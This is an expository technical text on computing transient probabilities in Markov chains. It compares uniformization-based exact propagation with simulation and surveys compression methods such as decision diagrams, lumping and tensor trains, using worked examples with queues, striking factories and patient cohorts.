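Both systems run in continuous time, so the solution is a matrix exponential, as for the gene switch. For large systems the usual way to compute it is uniformization, which replaces the continuous-time chain with a discrete one that can move only when a random clock ticks:

1. Make the target states absorbing, so that being there at time t means having reached them by then.
2. Choose a clock rate q at least as high as the total rate of leaving any state.
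3. At each tick, let the system move from state i to state j with probability Rᵢⱼ/q, where Rᵢⱼ is the rate of that move. With the remaining probability it stays where it is. These probabilities form a transition matrix P.
4. The number of ticks in time t has a Poisson distribution with mean qt. Multiply the state probabilities after j ticks by the probability of exactly j ticks, and add up the results for all j:

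p(t) = sum over j of e^(−qt)(qt)ʲ/j! × p(0)Pʲ

5. End the sum when the Poisson probability of all the remaining terms is below the permitted truncation error.

The discrete chain reproduces the original rates because ticks come at rate q, and a fraction Rᵢⱼ/q of the ticks in state i cause a move to state j. In a state with a low exit rate, most ticks cause no move.

A shop counter has room for two customers. One customer arrives per minute on average, and the clerk can serve two per minute. We want the probability that the counter, starting empty, fills up within a minute. The exit rate is highest with one customer present, at 1 + 2 = 3 per minute, so q = 3. At each tick, an empty counter gets a customer with probability 1/3. A counter with one customer fills up with probability 1/3 and becomes empty with probability 2/3.

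| Ticks in the minute | Probability of that many ticks | Probability of having filled by then | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.1991 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2240 | 0.1111 | 0.02489 |
| 3 | 0.2240 | 0.1852 | 0.04149 |
| 4 | 0.1680 | 0.2593 | 0.04356 |
| 5 | 0.1008 | 0.3251 | 0.03278 |
| 6 | 0.0504 | 0.3855 | 0.01943 |
| 7 | 0.0216 | 0.4403 | 0.00951 |
| 8 to 14 | 0.0119 | 0.49 to 0.71 | 0.00607 |

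The products add up to 0.1777. The probability of more than 14 ticks is less than one in a million, so the truncation error is smaller than that. Five more ticks would reduce the error to less than one in ten billion.

Extra accuracy takes even less additional work when qt is large, because the standard deviation of the number of ticks is only √(qt). In the two-queue system with c = 31, the highest exit rate is 124 + 2 + 4 = 130, so a horizon of 50 time units has 6,500 ticks on average. Reducing the truncation error to 10⁻⁶ takes about 6,900 steps, and reducing it to 10⁻¹⁰ takes about 7,000. In the slides for the study, Parker, Norman and colleagues report that 10⁻¹⁰ is possible without a noticeable slowdown. Reducing a simulation's sampling error by the same factor of 10,000 would take 100 million times as many runs.

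### Comparing the work

Each step of the exact calculation multiplies a vector by P, which takes about one multiplication for each of P's M non-zero entries. With roughly qt steps, the total work is of order qtM. A simulated run has at most qt events on average, so N runs take work of order qtN. Both totals contain the factor qt, so they grow linearly with the horizon, and the choice between the methods depends on whether M or N is larger, apart from constant factors.

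N follows from the required-runs formula, (1 − p)/(pe²). For a model with 5 million non-zero entries and a relative error of 1%, the comparison is:

| Probability of the event | Runs needed | Method with less work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90,000 | Simulation, by a factor of about 55 |
| 0.01 | 990,000 | Simulation, by a factor of about 5 |
| 0.002 | 5 million | About equal |
| 0.0001 | 100 million | Exact propagation, by a factor of about 20 |

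Setting N equal to M gives the break-even probability, 1/(1 + Me²). If a relative error of 10% is good enough, that probability falls from 0.002 to 0.00002, and simulation takes less work in every row of the table.

The constant factors can be large. A simulated event requires random numbers and a search through the possible moves, which takes longer than one multiplication. But many runs have far fewer than qt events. In the two-queue system with c = 31, the first queue fills almost at once and then can't accept a new message until one moves on, which happens every 0.55 time units on average. A run over 50 time units therefore has about 300 events, while qt is 6,500. This doesn't speed up the exact method, because q has to match the busiest state even if the system rarely visits it.

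Doubling c makes M about four times as large and nearly doubles q, so by the formula the exact calculation takes almost eight times as much work. Younes and colleagues found that simulation time for large queues grew only in proportion to c.

### A test that stops early

The two questions are only whether a probability is above or below 0.5, and simulation can often settle that without a good estimate of the probability. Younes and colleagues used Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential probability ratio test, which determines after every run whether to stop and give an answer or run the simulation again.

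The user first chooses an indifference region, a range around the threshold in which either answer is acceptable. With a region from 0.495 to 0.505, the test compares the hypothesis that the system fills with probability 0.495 to the hypothesis that it fills with probability 0.505. It tracks how many times more probable the results so far are under the first hypothesis than under the second. Each run multiplies this ratio by 0.495/0.505 if the system fills and by 0.505/0.495 if it doesn't. If the user accepts a 1% chance of error in either direction, the program reports "below 0.5" when the ratio reaches 0.99/0.01 = 99 and "above 0.5" when it falls to 1/99.

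The two factors cancel each other out, so only the difference between the two counts matters. Since (0.505/0.495)²³⁰ is just over 99, the program stops as soon as one outcome leads the other by 230 runs. How long this takes depends on the true probability. Wald's approximations give these averages:

| True probability | Runs for a 1% chance of error | Runs for a chance of error of 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
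| 0 | 230 | 920 |
| 0.4 | 1,150 | 4,600 |
| 0.495 | 22,500 | 92,100 |
| 0.5 | 52,800 | 848,000 |

A test with a fixed number of runs and the same 1% limits would need about 54,000 runs whatever the true probability was. The sequential test avoids most of those runs when the true probability is far from the threshold. Inside the indifference region, it doesn't guarantee which answer it will return.

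The exact calculation can also stop early. Its running total never falls, so it can stop once the total passes 0.5 or the remaining Poisson probability is too small to bring it there. But most of the Poisson probability lies within a few times √(qt) of the mean, so neither normally happens until most of the steps are complete. Stopping early saved around 10% of the steps in the larger polling systems.

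Sampling can quickly show that a probability is below 0.5 without estimating it closely. In the two-queue system, the second server is more than twice as fast as the first, so the probability that a second queue with 31 places fills within 50 time units is far below one in a million. About 230 runs are enough to show that this probability is below 0.5, but estimating it to within 10% of its value would take more than 100 million runs.

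### Memory runs out before time

Younes and colleagues ran their experiments on a 500 MHz PC with a 700 MB memory limit. They set the truncation error to 10⁻⁶ and used the indifference region from the example above. As expected from the formulas, computing time for both methods grew roughly linearly with the horizon until simulation runs ended early or the exact calculation reached a steady state. The time for exact propagation also grew in proportion to the number of states, while simulation time grew much more slowly.

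Memory limited the exact method. It stored three vectors, each with an 8-byte number for every state, so 700 MB could hold at most 31 million states even if the matrix took no space. In practice the limit was about 27 million. The polling system has 15 million states with 19 stations, but with 20 stations the three vectors alone take 755 MB. A simulation has to store only the current state, and the charts for the polling system go up to about 10¹⁴ states.

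Simulation was slow when the true probability was close to the threshold. With ten stations, the probability of a second poll passes the threshold of 0.5 at a horizon of about 9.71, roughly when the server has dealt with all ten messages. The number of simulation runs peaked sharply there, but this did not affect the exact calculation. At a horizon of 40, reducing the permitted chance of error from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ doubled the simulation time, while making the indifference region 100 times narrower multiplied the time by 100. With a permitted chance of error of 10⁻⁴, the two methods took equally long when the region extended 0.00007 to either side of the threshold.

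In the 2004 version of the study, Younes and colleagues therefore recommend trying simulation first while engineers are still designing a system, and using exact methods when they need very accurate results. Simulation is also easy to divide among processors because the runs are independent, and the speedup was nearly proportional to the number used.

### What current machines can hold

Memory is still the main constraint. PRISM's default method stores two to four 8-byte numbers per state, which limits it to 10 to 100 million states on a typical PC, according to its manual. Decision diagrams, which store regular structure compactly, can raise this limit to 10¹⁰ or 10¹¹ states for some models.

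The matrix can take more space than the vectors. One of PRISM's examples has 41.6 million states and 450 million non-zero entries, about 11 per state. If each entry takes 8 bytes for its value and 4 for its position, the matrix takes 5.4 GB and a vector takes 0.33 GB. Storing the zeros as well would be impractical even for much smaller models. *Waiting time analysis in a finite-capacity multi-server systems with dynamic priorities* (2026) describes a queueing model with 80 beds and a total capacity of 100, which has 249,480 states that matter for the waiting time. A full matrix for these states would take about 464 GB. A sparse matrix with ten non-zero entries per state would take about 30 MB.

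Most current programs nevertheless list every state and transition. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) reports that model checkers now very often store their models this way internally, and introduces a common file format for exchanging such lists. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of the program Storm on 96 benchmark problems, with limits of 12 GB of memory and 30 minutes. Storm's standard method, which uses sparse matrices, solved 73 problems, ran out of memory on 16 and out of time on only three, and gave incorrect results on four. Many of these problems also involve decisions, so not all are forecasts of the kind discussed here, but the pattern is the same as in 2006.

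One way around the limit is to keep most of the model on disk. Hartmanns and Hermanns (2015), in *Explicit Model Checking of Very Large MDP using Partitioning and Secondary Storage*, divide the states into parts and load them into memory as needed. They found that this significantly extended the range of models they could solve, although the method struggled with one test model. *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026) still describes the size of the state space as a long-standing bottleneck and notes that programs slow down sharply when a model doesn't fit in memory.

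Graphics processors have greatly increased the speed of exact propagation for some models. In *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested their program, Tessa, on a system of queues with room for three tasks each. Tessa computed the probability that a certain combination of queues fills up within a given number of steps. Ten such queues have 4¹⁰, or about a million, states. Many queues can change in the same step, so each state has many possible successors and the transition matrix is far from sparse. Tessa keeps a table with one probability per state and updates it directly from the rules for the separate queues, so it never has to build the matrix.

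With ten queues and ten steps, Tessa was more than 100 times faster than the next fastest program. With nine queues and 500 steps, it was about 40 times faster than Storm's sparse method, and both running times grew linearly with the horizon. Tessa ran on a graphics processor and the other programs on a CPU, so the comparison combines the effects of hardware and method. The graphics processor's 11 GB of memory limits model size. One table of probabilities takes 2.1 GB for 14 queues, 8.6 GB for 15 and 34 GB for 16.

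More memory helps little against this kind of growth. Li and colleagues' test computer had 128 GB of main memory, about 187 times the limit in the 2006 study. That would hold three vectors for the polling system with 27 stations instead of 19.

### Long horizons

For a long horizon, the exact calculation can often stop before taking all qt steps. Once the probabilities have settled, as in the earthquake forecast, the program can multiply the last result by all the remaining Poisson probability. Choosing q strictly above the highest exit rate guarantees that the probabilities settle, because every state then has some chance of staying put at a tick, so the chain can't get locked into a cycle.

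Exact propagation had a clear advantage in the two-queue system because its computing time stopped growing beyond a certain horizon, while the simulated runs kept getting longer. In the polling system, the simulated runs also stopped getting longer, because each one ends when the server polls station 1 again.

It is hard to recognize a steady state without knowing its value in advance. Younes and colleagues corrected an earlier error analysis, showing that the result must be within ε/8 of its limit, rather than ε/4, to keep the whole error range no wider than ε. The program can't measure the distance to an unknown limit, so in practice it stops when successive results differ by very little, which is weaker evidence that the result is close enough. If the distance to the limit shrinks by only 0.01% per step, a change of 10⁻⁷ still leaves the result about 10⁻³ away.

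In the two-queue system, the full state is absorbing and the system can always reach it, so the probability of having filled must eventually approach 1. With 31 places per queue, however, this takes so long that successive results look identical while the probability is still almost zero. A program that stops once the results look identical gives the right answer for a horizon of 10,000 time units but would be wrong for an extremely long one.

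Repeated squaring also shortens the calculation. Squaring P gives P², squaring that gives P⁴, and ten squarings give P¹⁰²⁴. If P has n states and no zero entries, each squaring takes n³ multiplications, while one ordinary step with a vector takes n². For 1,024 steps, squaring therefore takes 10n³ multiplications and ordinary stepping takes 1,024n², so squaring saves work only below about 100 states, which is why it suited the gene switch with four configurations.

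For sparse matrices, squaring has another disadvantage, called fill-in. An entry of P² is non-zero whenever the system can move from one state to the other in two steps, so each squaring replaces zeros with positive numbers. If a single queue's length changes by at most one per step, a typical row of P has three non-zero entries. The same row has five in P², nine in P⁴ and, if the queue is long enough, 2,049 in P¹⁰²⁴.

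In the two-queue system with c = 31, the rate matrix has 6,819 non-zero entries, so the 6,900 steps for a horizon of 50 take about 47 million multiplications. Covering the same horizon by repeatedly squaring a matrix takes only about 13 squarings, but the matrix soon has few zeros left, so they require around 100 billion multiplications. For a model with 27 million states, storing the full matrix would take almost 6 petabytes.

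### Combining exact propagation and simulation

Some requirements contain one probability inside another. In a third model from the 2006 study, a robot crosses a square grid where a wandering janitor sometimes blocks its way. The robot must have at least a 90% chance of reaching the far corner within 100 time units while passing only through states from which it has at least a 50% chance of contacting its base within the next 7 time units.

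Simulation alone works poorly here because the program needs a separate set of runs in every state along a run to test the chance of contact. Each test can give a wrong answer, so they all have to be stricter than a single test would be, and the outer test needs more runs to allow for their errors.

Exact propagation can answer the inner question for all starting states at once. The program uses a column with one entry per state, instead of carrying a row of state probabilities forward. The column starts with a 1 for each target state and a 0 for every other state, and at each step the program replaces it with P times the column. After j steps, each entry is the probability of reaching the target within j ticks from the corresponding state. The work is of the same order as for a single starting state.

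Younes and colleagues therefore combined the methods. Their program first computes the chance of contact for every state exactly, then simulates the robot's journey and looks up the stored answer in each state it visits. The costs are:

- exact propagation for both questions: q × 100 × M + q × 7 × M
- the combined method: q × 7 × M + q × 100 × N

The exact method can be faster for small models, but the combined method was faster for larger ones, where M is much greater than N. The formulas limit the gain to a factor of 107/7, or about 15, because the inner question still requires exact propagation. The memory limit remains and is slightly tighter, at 23 million states for 700 MB, because solving for all states requires a fourth vector.

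Exact calculation and simulation can also be combined on the same path. Uniformization requires exponentially distributed waiting times, but many real service times are more predictable. Simulation can draw times from almost any distribution, though rare events are still hard to estimate. In *Transient Evaluation of Non-Markovian Models by Stochastic State Classes and Simulation*, Dengler, Carnevali and colleagues (2024) calculate the first few events exactly and simulate the rest.

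In one example, four activities start together and have uniformly distributed durations, and the event of interest is that activity A finishes last. If all four durations have the same distribution, the event has probability 1/4, and a plain simulation run has variance 1/4 × 3/4 = 0.1875. There is also a 1/4 chance that A finishes first, which rules the event out, so those cases need no simulation. In the remaining 3/4, the event has probability 1/3. Simulating only these cases and multiplying the result by 3/4 gives a variance of (3/4)² × 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.125 per run. Calculating the first two finishes exactly reduces the variance to 0.0625, a third of the plain simulation's.

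In experiments by Dengler and colleagues, their method took less computing time and gave less variable estimates than plain simulation or importance sampling, and its results for rare events were promising. The exact part of the method has to stay short because the formulas for the remaining times can split into more pieces with each event.

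## Factories on strike: compressing a very large state space

The exact calculations for the queueing systems ran out of memory because they stored a number for every state. A program can sometimes avoid this by storing the probabilities, or the rules that produce them, in compressed form. Holtzen, Junges and colleagues (2021) introduce one such method in *Model Checking Finite-Horizon Markov Chains with Probabilistic Inference*, using a model of n factories. Each day, factory i goes on strike with probability pᵢ if it is working, and goes back to work with probability qᵢ if it is on strike, independently of the other factories. The forecast is the probability that all n factories are on strike together on at least one of the next h days.

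Each factory is either working or on strike, so there are 2ⁿ states. Any combination of strikes can follow any other, so none of the 4ⁿ entries of the transition matrix is zero. At 8 bytes per number, the memory needed is:

| Factories | States | Memory for the state probabilities | Matrix entries | Memory for the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 8 KB | 1.05 million | 8.4 MB |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.26 MB | 1.07 billion | 8.6 GB |
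| 20 | 1,048,576 | 8.4 MB | 1.1 trillion | 8.8 TB |

### Decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram is a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in "true" or "false". Drawn as a full tree, a chart of n questions would have 2ⁿ endings. The program shrinks the tree by drawing identical parts only once and by leaving out any question whose two answers lead to the same place.

The diagram shows how to determine whether three factories, all working today, will all be on strike tomorrow. It has one box per factory, each with the question of whether that factory will be on strike. The "no" arrow from any box goes straight to "false", and the "yes" arrow goes to the next factory's box or, from the third box, to "true". The full tree has seven questions and eight endings, while the diagram has three questions and two endings.

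To calculate the probability, the program works backward from the endings, giving "true" the value 1 and "false" the value 0. Each box's value is the average of the values its two arrows lead to, weighted by the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If factories 1, 2 and 3 go on strike with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the box for factory 3 has the value 0.3, the one for factory 2 has 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and the one for factory 1 has 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.006.

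The model checkers Storm and Prism can store the whole transition matrix in a similar diagram with numbers as endings. Each question is whether a particular factory is on strike today or will be tomorrow, and the ending is the matrix entry. This saves space only if many entries are equal, because each different number needs its own ending. An entry is a product of n factors, one per factory, and each factor is pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ, qᵢ or 1 − qᵢ. Ten identical factories give at most 286 different products, but ten different ones can give 4¹⁰, or about a million. For ten different factories, Holtzen and colleagues report a diagram with 1.9 million nodes, counting both questions and endings, which is only slightly fewer than the 2.1 million in a full tree with 20 questions on each path.

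### Storing paths instead of transitions

Holtzen and colleagues' program, Rubicon, translates a model written for Prism into Dice, a programming language with built-in random choices, and Dice then builds a diagram of the paths that reach the target. The diagram's shape depends only on which choices lead to the target. The probabilities are labels on the arrows, so the diagram is the same size whether they are all equal or all different.

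A two-day forecast for factories 1 and 2 shows how the diagram shares its parts. Suppose they end a strike with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4:

| On strike on day 1 | Probability | Chance that both are on strike on day 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.02 | Target already reached | 0.0200 |
| Only factory 1 | 0.08 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.0080 |
| Only factory 2 | 0.18 | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.0108 |
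| Neither | 0.72 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.0144 |

The contributions add up to 0.0532. In the second and fourth rows, the last question is whether factory 2 starts a strike, so they share one box in the diagram. The diagram has eight questions, compared with 15 in the full tree.

This method is a form of weighted model counting. The yes-or-no choices become variables in a logical formula that is true when the target is reached. Each combination of choices that makes the formula true has a weight, which is the product of the probabilities of its choices. The sum of these weights is the probability of reaching the target. For example, the event "at least two of the three factories are on strike tomorrow" includes four combinations, with weights 0.014, 0.024, 0.054 and 0.006, so its probability is 0.098. The diagram produces the same sum without listing the combinations.

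The path diagram's size grows linearly with the horizon but exponentially with the number of factories. The chances for later days depend on which factories are on strike now, so at each question the diagram may have to distinguish up to 2ⁿ situations for n factories. With one question per factory, it needs at most n × 2ⁿ questions per day. For ten factories that is 10,240 per day, or about 100,000 for ten days, compared with 1.9 million nodes for the matrix. The size also depends heavily on the order of the questions, and Rubicon keeps them in chronological order to guarantee the linear growth.

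### Rubicon against Storm and Prism

Holtzen and colleagues ran the programs on a server with 512 GB of memory. With a horizon of ten days and a limit of 30 minutes, Storm and Prism could not handle more than 15 factories. Rubicon could handle models with about ten times as many states, which means only three or four more factories, since each factory doubles the number of states.

In a second version, each day's weather depends on the previous day's and affects every factory's chance of a strike. The factories are no longer independent, but Rubicon was still orders of magnitude faster than Storm. The path diagram still works well because strikes at different factories are independent once the weather is known.

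The third test was the Herman protocol, in which a ring of identical processes pass tokens around until one token is left. Hensel and colleagues note that identical processes cannot do this without random choices. If every process flips a coin with the same bias, the matrix has few different entries and Storm's matrix diagram works well. When Holtzen and colleagues gave each process its own random bias, the matrix diagram failed completely with 17 and 19 processes. The change did not affect Rubicon or Storm's other method, which lists every non-zero entry of the matrix. That method took a long time to build the model but then handled additional steps very efficiently, so it worked best for long horizons.

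The fourth model has eight queues with room for three tasks each. Its matrix diagram is small, but Storm also stores the state probabilities in a diagram, and the probabilities soon take too many different values for that diagram to stay small. Rubicon was faster than the method that lists every entry, but only for horizons of up to about ten steps.

Rubicon did badly on several standard tests. It was not competitive on models of an unreliable circuit, a contract-signing protocol and the election of a leader in a network. Its results were mixed for a protocol that sends a file in chunks and retries each chunk a limited number of times:

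| Chunks | Retries | Horizon | Rubicon, seconds | Storm, matrix diagram | Storm, list of entries | Nodes in the path diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 10 | 0.48 | 0.40 | under 0.1 | 6 |
| 16 | 3 | 40 | 13.89 | 0.40 | under 0.1 | 146 |
| 128 | 2 | 10 | 0.73 | 0.78 | under 0.1 | 5 |
| 128 | 2 | 20 | 5.25 | 1.28 | under 0.1 | 33 |

The finished diagrams are tiny, so nearly all of Rubicon's time must go into building them. In the first pair of rows, quadrupling the horizon multiplied the running time by 29. The guarantee of linear growth covers the diagram's size, not the work of building it.

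The factory results also overstate Rubicon's advantage, because an exact calculation doesn't need the matrix. As in the cell-cycle model, a program can update a table of the 2ⁿ state probabilities one factory at a time, with two multiplications per state and factory. For 15 factories this takes about a million multiplications per day, roughly a thousandth of the number needed with the full matrix. Tessa, the program that updates such tables on a graphics processor, works in much the same way. Li and colleagues ran it on the factories with weather. With 16 factories, the most that any of the older programs could handle, it was more than 100 times faster than the next fastest program, which was not Rubicon. The running times of all the programs, including Tessa's, still grew exponentially with the number of factories.

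### One diagram for many parameter values

The probabilities in a model are usually estimates, so a forecaster may want to repeat the calculation for many plausible values, as the parametric bootstrap did for the earthquake model. With a path diagram, the program only has to change the labels and work backward through the boxes again. Holtzen and colleagues measured the time in seconds for building each kind of diagram and for using it:

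| Model | Rubicon, build once | Rubicon, each new set of values | Storm, build matrix diagram | Storm, solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herman, 13 processes, 10 steps | 3 | under 1 | 32 | 18 |
| Herman, 17 processes, 10 steps | 45 | 28 | over 1,800 | – |
| 12 factories, 15 days | 2 | under 1 | 59 | 286 |
| 15 factories, 15 days | 40 | 4 | over 1,800 | – |

For 15 factories, evaluating a thousand sets of values would take about 67 minutes if Rubicon reused one diagram and more than 12 hours if it rebuilt the diagram each time. For the Herman protocol with 17 processes, reuse would make the work only 2.6 times faster, because evaluating each new set of values takes more than half as long as building the diagram. Storm can also derive a general formula for the answer, with the probabilities left as symbols, but it didn't finish within half an hour for any of the four models.

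### Merging states that behave alike

If the factories are identical, the forecast depends only on how many are on strike. Lumping replaces each group of equivalent states with a single state. The result is exact if, for any two states s and s′ in the same group and for every group C,

sum over j in C of Pₛⱼ = sum over j in C of Pₛ′ⱼ

All the states in a group must have the same total probability of moving to each group. The target must also consist of complete groups. A closely related method in model checking is called bisimulation minimization, and Storm offers it.

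Suppose three factories each go on strike with probability 0.2 and end a strike with probability 0.4. The eight states form four groups, containing 1, 3, 3 and 1 states:

| On strike today | 0 tomorrow | 1 tomorrow | 2 tomorrow | 3 tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.512 | 0.384 | 0.096 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.256 | 0.512 | 0.208 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 0.128 | 0.416 | 0.384 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.288 | 0.432 | 0.216 |

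For example, if one factory is on strike today, two can be on strike tomorrow in two ways. Either that factory stays on strike and exactly one of the other two joins it, with probability 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.192, or its strike ends and both of the others go on strike, with probability 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016. The total probability is 0.208, whichever factory is on strike today.

If no factory is on strike today, the probability that all three are on strike tomorrow is 0.008. The probability that this first happens on the second day is 0.512 × 0.008 + 0.384 × 0.024 + 0.096 × 0.072 = 0.0202, so the forecast probability that it happens within two days is 0.0282.

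With 100 identical factories, lumping reduces about 10³⁰ states to 101. With two types of 50 factories each, the program has to count strikes separately for each type, which takes 51 × 51 = 2,601 states. If all 100 factories are different, every group contains only one state, so lumping doesn't reduce their number. Treating similar factories as identical makes the model smaller but introduces error. For example, replacing three factories' starting probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with their average raises the chance that all three are on strike tomorrow by a third, from 0.006 to 0.008.

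### Tensor trains

A tensor train stores a large table of probabilities as a chain of small ones. Suppose a system has d parts with m possible values each, so the full table has mᵈ entries. For each part k and each of its values i, the train stores a small matrix Gₖ(i). To find the probability of a state, we multiply the matrices for its values:

p(i₁, i₂, …, i_d) = G₁(i₁) × G₂(i₂) × … × G_d(i_d)

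The first matrix has only one row and the last has only one column, so the product is a single number. Gelß, Matera and colleagues (2026), in *On low-rank tensor train approximability for linear nearest neighbor systems*, give an upper bound of dmr² stored numbers, where the rank r is the largest number of rows or columns in any of the matrices. With d = 100 factories, m = 2 states per factory and r = 10, the train stores at most 100 × 2 × 10² = 20,000 numbers, while the full table has about 10³⁰ entries.

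The rank depends on how closely the parts are connected. If they are independent, each small matrix is just one number, a probability, and the rank is 1. Now suppose two factories each strike with probability 0.1 in sunshine and 0.5 in rain, and both kinds of weather are equally likely:

| | Factory 2 works | Factory 2 strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Factory 1 works | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Factory 1 strikes | 0.17 | 0.13 |

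The rows are not multiples of each other, so this table has rank 2. It is the average of two tables with rank 1, one for each kind of weather. The rank would still be 2 with a hundred such factories. But if strikes depend on the weather on several days, the exact distribution is an average over all possible weather histories, and each additional day can double the rank.

For any system, the smallest possible rank at a given point in the chain is the rank of a matrix containing all the probabilities, with a row for every combination of values to the left of that point and a column for every combination to the right. For 20 factories split in the middle, this rank can be as high as 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A table of random numbers reaches that maximum, so its train would be no smaller than the full table.

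Programs keep the rank down by rounding the train after each step, which makes the distribution approximate. Gelß and colleagues study systems in which each part interacts only with its neighbors in the chain. They approximate the solution with powers of the matrix of rates. As they include higher powers, the error falls exponentially while the rank grows more slowly than exponentially. Under certain conditions, the rank needed for a given relative accuracy therefore doesn't depend on the number of parts. The result doesn't cover factors that affect all the parts at once, such as the weather.

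Zima, Nicholson and Gingrich's *Chemical master equation parameter exploration using DMRG* (2025) applies a tensor train to a gene switch with seven kinds of molecule. It computes the long-run distribution over about 583,000 states, few enough to compare the result with that of an ordinary sparse-matrix method. The solution for one set of reaction rates is a good starting point for similar rates, whereas simulation has to start again. The paper also describes an earlier study of a catalyst, in which the computation needed for simulation grew faster than that needed for a tensor train as the important events became rarer.

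But rounding errors can be larger than intended. *Time integration of quantized tensor trains using the interpolative dynamical low-rank approximation* (2025) computes how a distribution of particle velocities changes over time. Shorter time steps stopped improving the result once the error was about 0.01, far above the expected error, probably because the rounding was not optimal for the form in which the method stored the tensor train.

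Even a small overall error may be too large for a rare event. Overall error is usually measured as the square root of the sum of squared errors, divided by the square root of the sum of squared true probabilities. If 15 independent factories are each on strike a third of the time, all 15 are on strike on a given day with probability 7 × 10⁻⁸. An overall error of 0.1% would allow an error of up to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ in that one probability, about 175 times its true value. Ordinary rounding of a tensor train can also make a computed probability too high, which cannot happen with finite state projection, the method used for the bacterial gene switch.

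### Easy cases and worst cases

The original factory model turns out to be easy, even if all the factories are different. Let uₜ be the probability that all of them are on strike on day t, and vₖ the probability that all are on strike k days after a day when all were. Because the factories are independent, both are products of n separate two-state forecasts. Let fₜ be the probability that day t is the first day when all are on strike. If all are on strike on day t, this either happens for the first time or happened first on some earlier day s, so

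uₜ = fₜ + f₁vₜ₋₁ + f₂vₜ₋₂ + … + fₜ₋₁v₁

Each fₜ follows from the earlier ones. For the three different factories, suppose the third ends a strike with probability 0.2:

- u₁ = 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006
- u₂ = 0.14 × 0.28 × 0.45 = 0.01764
- v₁ = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24
- f₂ = 0.01764 − 0.006 × 0.24 = 0.0162

The two-day forecast is 0.006 + 0.0162 = 0.0222. The amount of computation grows only linearly with the number of factories, so a thousand would be feasible, whereas Storm and Prism could not handle more than 15.

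Li and colleagues use a similar example, in which N professors have to answer a scheduling poll. Each is away, answering or done, which makes 3ᴺ states. But the professors are independent and stay done once they have answered, so the probability that all have answered by the deadline is the product of N probabilities, each from a separate three-state forecast. Li and colleagues think it unlikely that any model-checking program can avoid the exponential growth in states. A general-purpose program may not use this shortcut, even though it is obvious to someone who knows the model.

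No shortcut works for every model, because exact inference is #P-hard in the worst case. #P (pronounced "sharp P") is a class of counting problems, such as finding how many combinations of true and false satisfy a logical formula. To see the connection, take a model that flips m fair coins and then checks whether the results satisfy a given formula. The probability that they do is

(number of solutions)/2ᵐ

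A method that quickly calculated this probability for every formula could therefore count the solutions of every formula. It would also show whether a formula has any solution, which would prove that P = NP. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Each compression therefore depends on a different kind of structure. Lumping needs interchangeable parts, a matrix diagram needs many equal entries, and a tensor train needs weak connections between the two sides of every cut. A path diagram needs many different histories that leave the same possibilities open. A change to the model can destroy one kind of structure and leave another intact. With random coin biases, for example, the matrix diagram failed on the Herman protocol, but the path diagram still worked.

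### What simulation would cost

A simulated run takes one random draw per factory per day, or at most 200 draws for 20 factories over ten days. Giving the factories different strike probabilities, or making them all depend on the weather, adds almost no computation.

The number of runs is the problem. Suppose every factory starts a strike with probability 0.2 and ends one with probability 0.4, as in the lumping example. The chance that all are on strike together at least once in ten days falls quickly as the number of factories grows:

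| Factories | States | Probability within ten days | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.030 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.00012 | 810,000 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 210 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 53 billion |

Adding five factories multiplies the number of states by 32 but the number of simulation runs needed by about 250. For this question, plain simulation is worse than even an uncompressed exact calculation, which needs about 42 million multiplications per day for 20 factories.

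Simulation is enough if the event is reasonably common or a small absolute error is acceptable. For example, the probability that at least ten of the 20 factories are on strike on day 10 is 0.092, and about 990 runs are enough to estimate it to within 10%. With a thousand different factories that all depend on the weather, a ten-day run would take about 10,000 draws, while a full table of probabilities would have more than 10³⁰⁰ entries.

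The hardness result doesn't contradict this, because it concerns exact answers. With 10,000 runs, the standard error in the coin-flipping model is at most 0.005 for any formula. But if the formula has 50 variables and only one solution, each run has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵ of finding it, so it would take around 10¹⁵ runs to find it once.

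## Patients and loans: when the future depends on history

In the factory model, the chance of a strike tomorrow depends only on which factories are on strike today and, in one version, on the weather. A patient's risk of dying may also depend on how long ago the disease began, and a borrower who recently missed a payment is more likely to miss another. Exact propagation must include this history in the state, which multiplies the number of states, while a simulation only has to store it for the one patient or loan being simulated.

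Health economists use both methods. A cohort model uses exact propagation to track the share of a patient group in each health state over time. A microsimulation simulates individual patients' lives at random and averages the results. According to *Quantitative analytical frameworks for benefit-risk assessment in health technology assessment*, both kinds of model advance in cycles, fixed intervals whose length the modeler chooses to suit the disease.

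### One cohort or many patients

Suppose a chronic disease has these yearly probabilities:

| | Healthy next year | Sick next year | Dead next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Sick | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Dead | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A cohort model multiplies the row of shares by this matrix once per cycle. J. Robert Beck and Stephen Pauker introduced the method to medicine in 1983, as Iskandar (2018) recounts in *A theoretical foundation for state-transition cohort models in health decision analysis*. If everyone starts healthy, the shares are:

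| Year | Healthy | Sick | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9000 | 0.0800 | 0.0200 |
| 2 | 0.8100 | 0.1360 | 0.0540 |
| 3 | 0.7290 | 0.1736 | 0.0974 |

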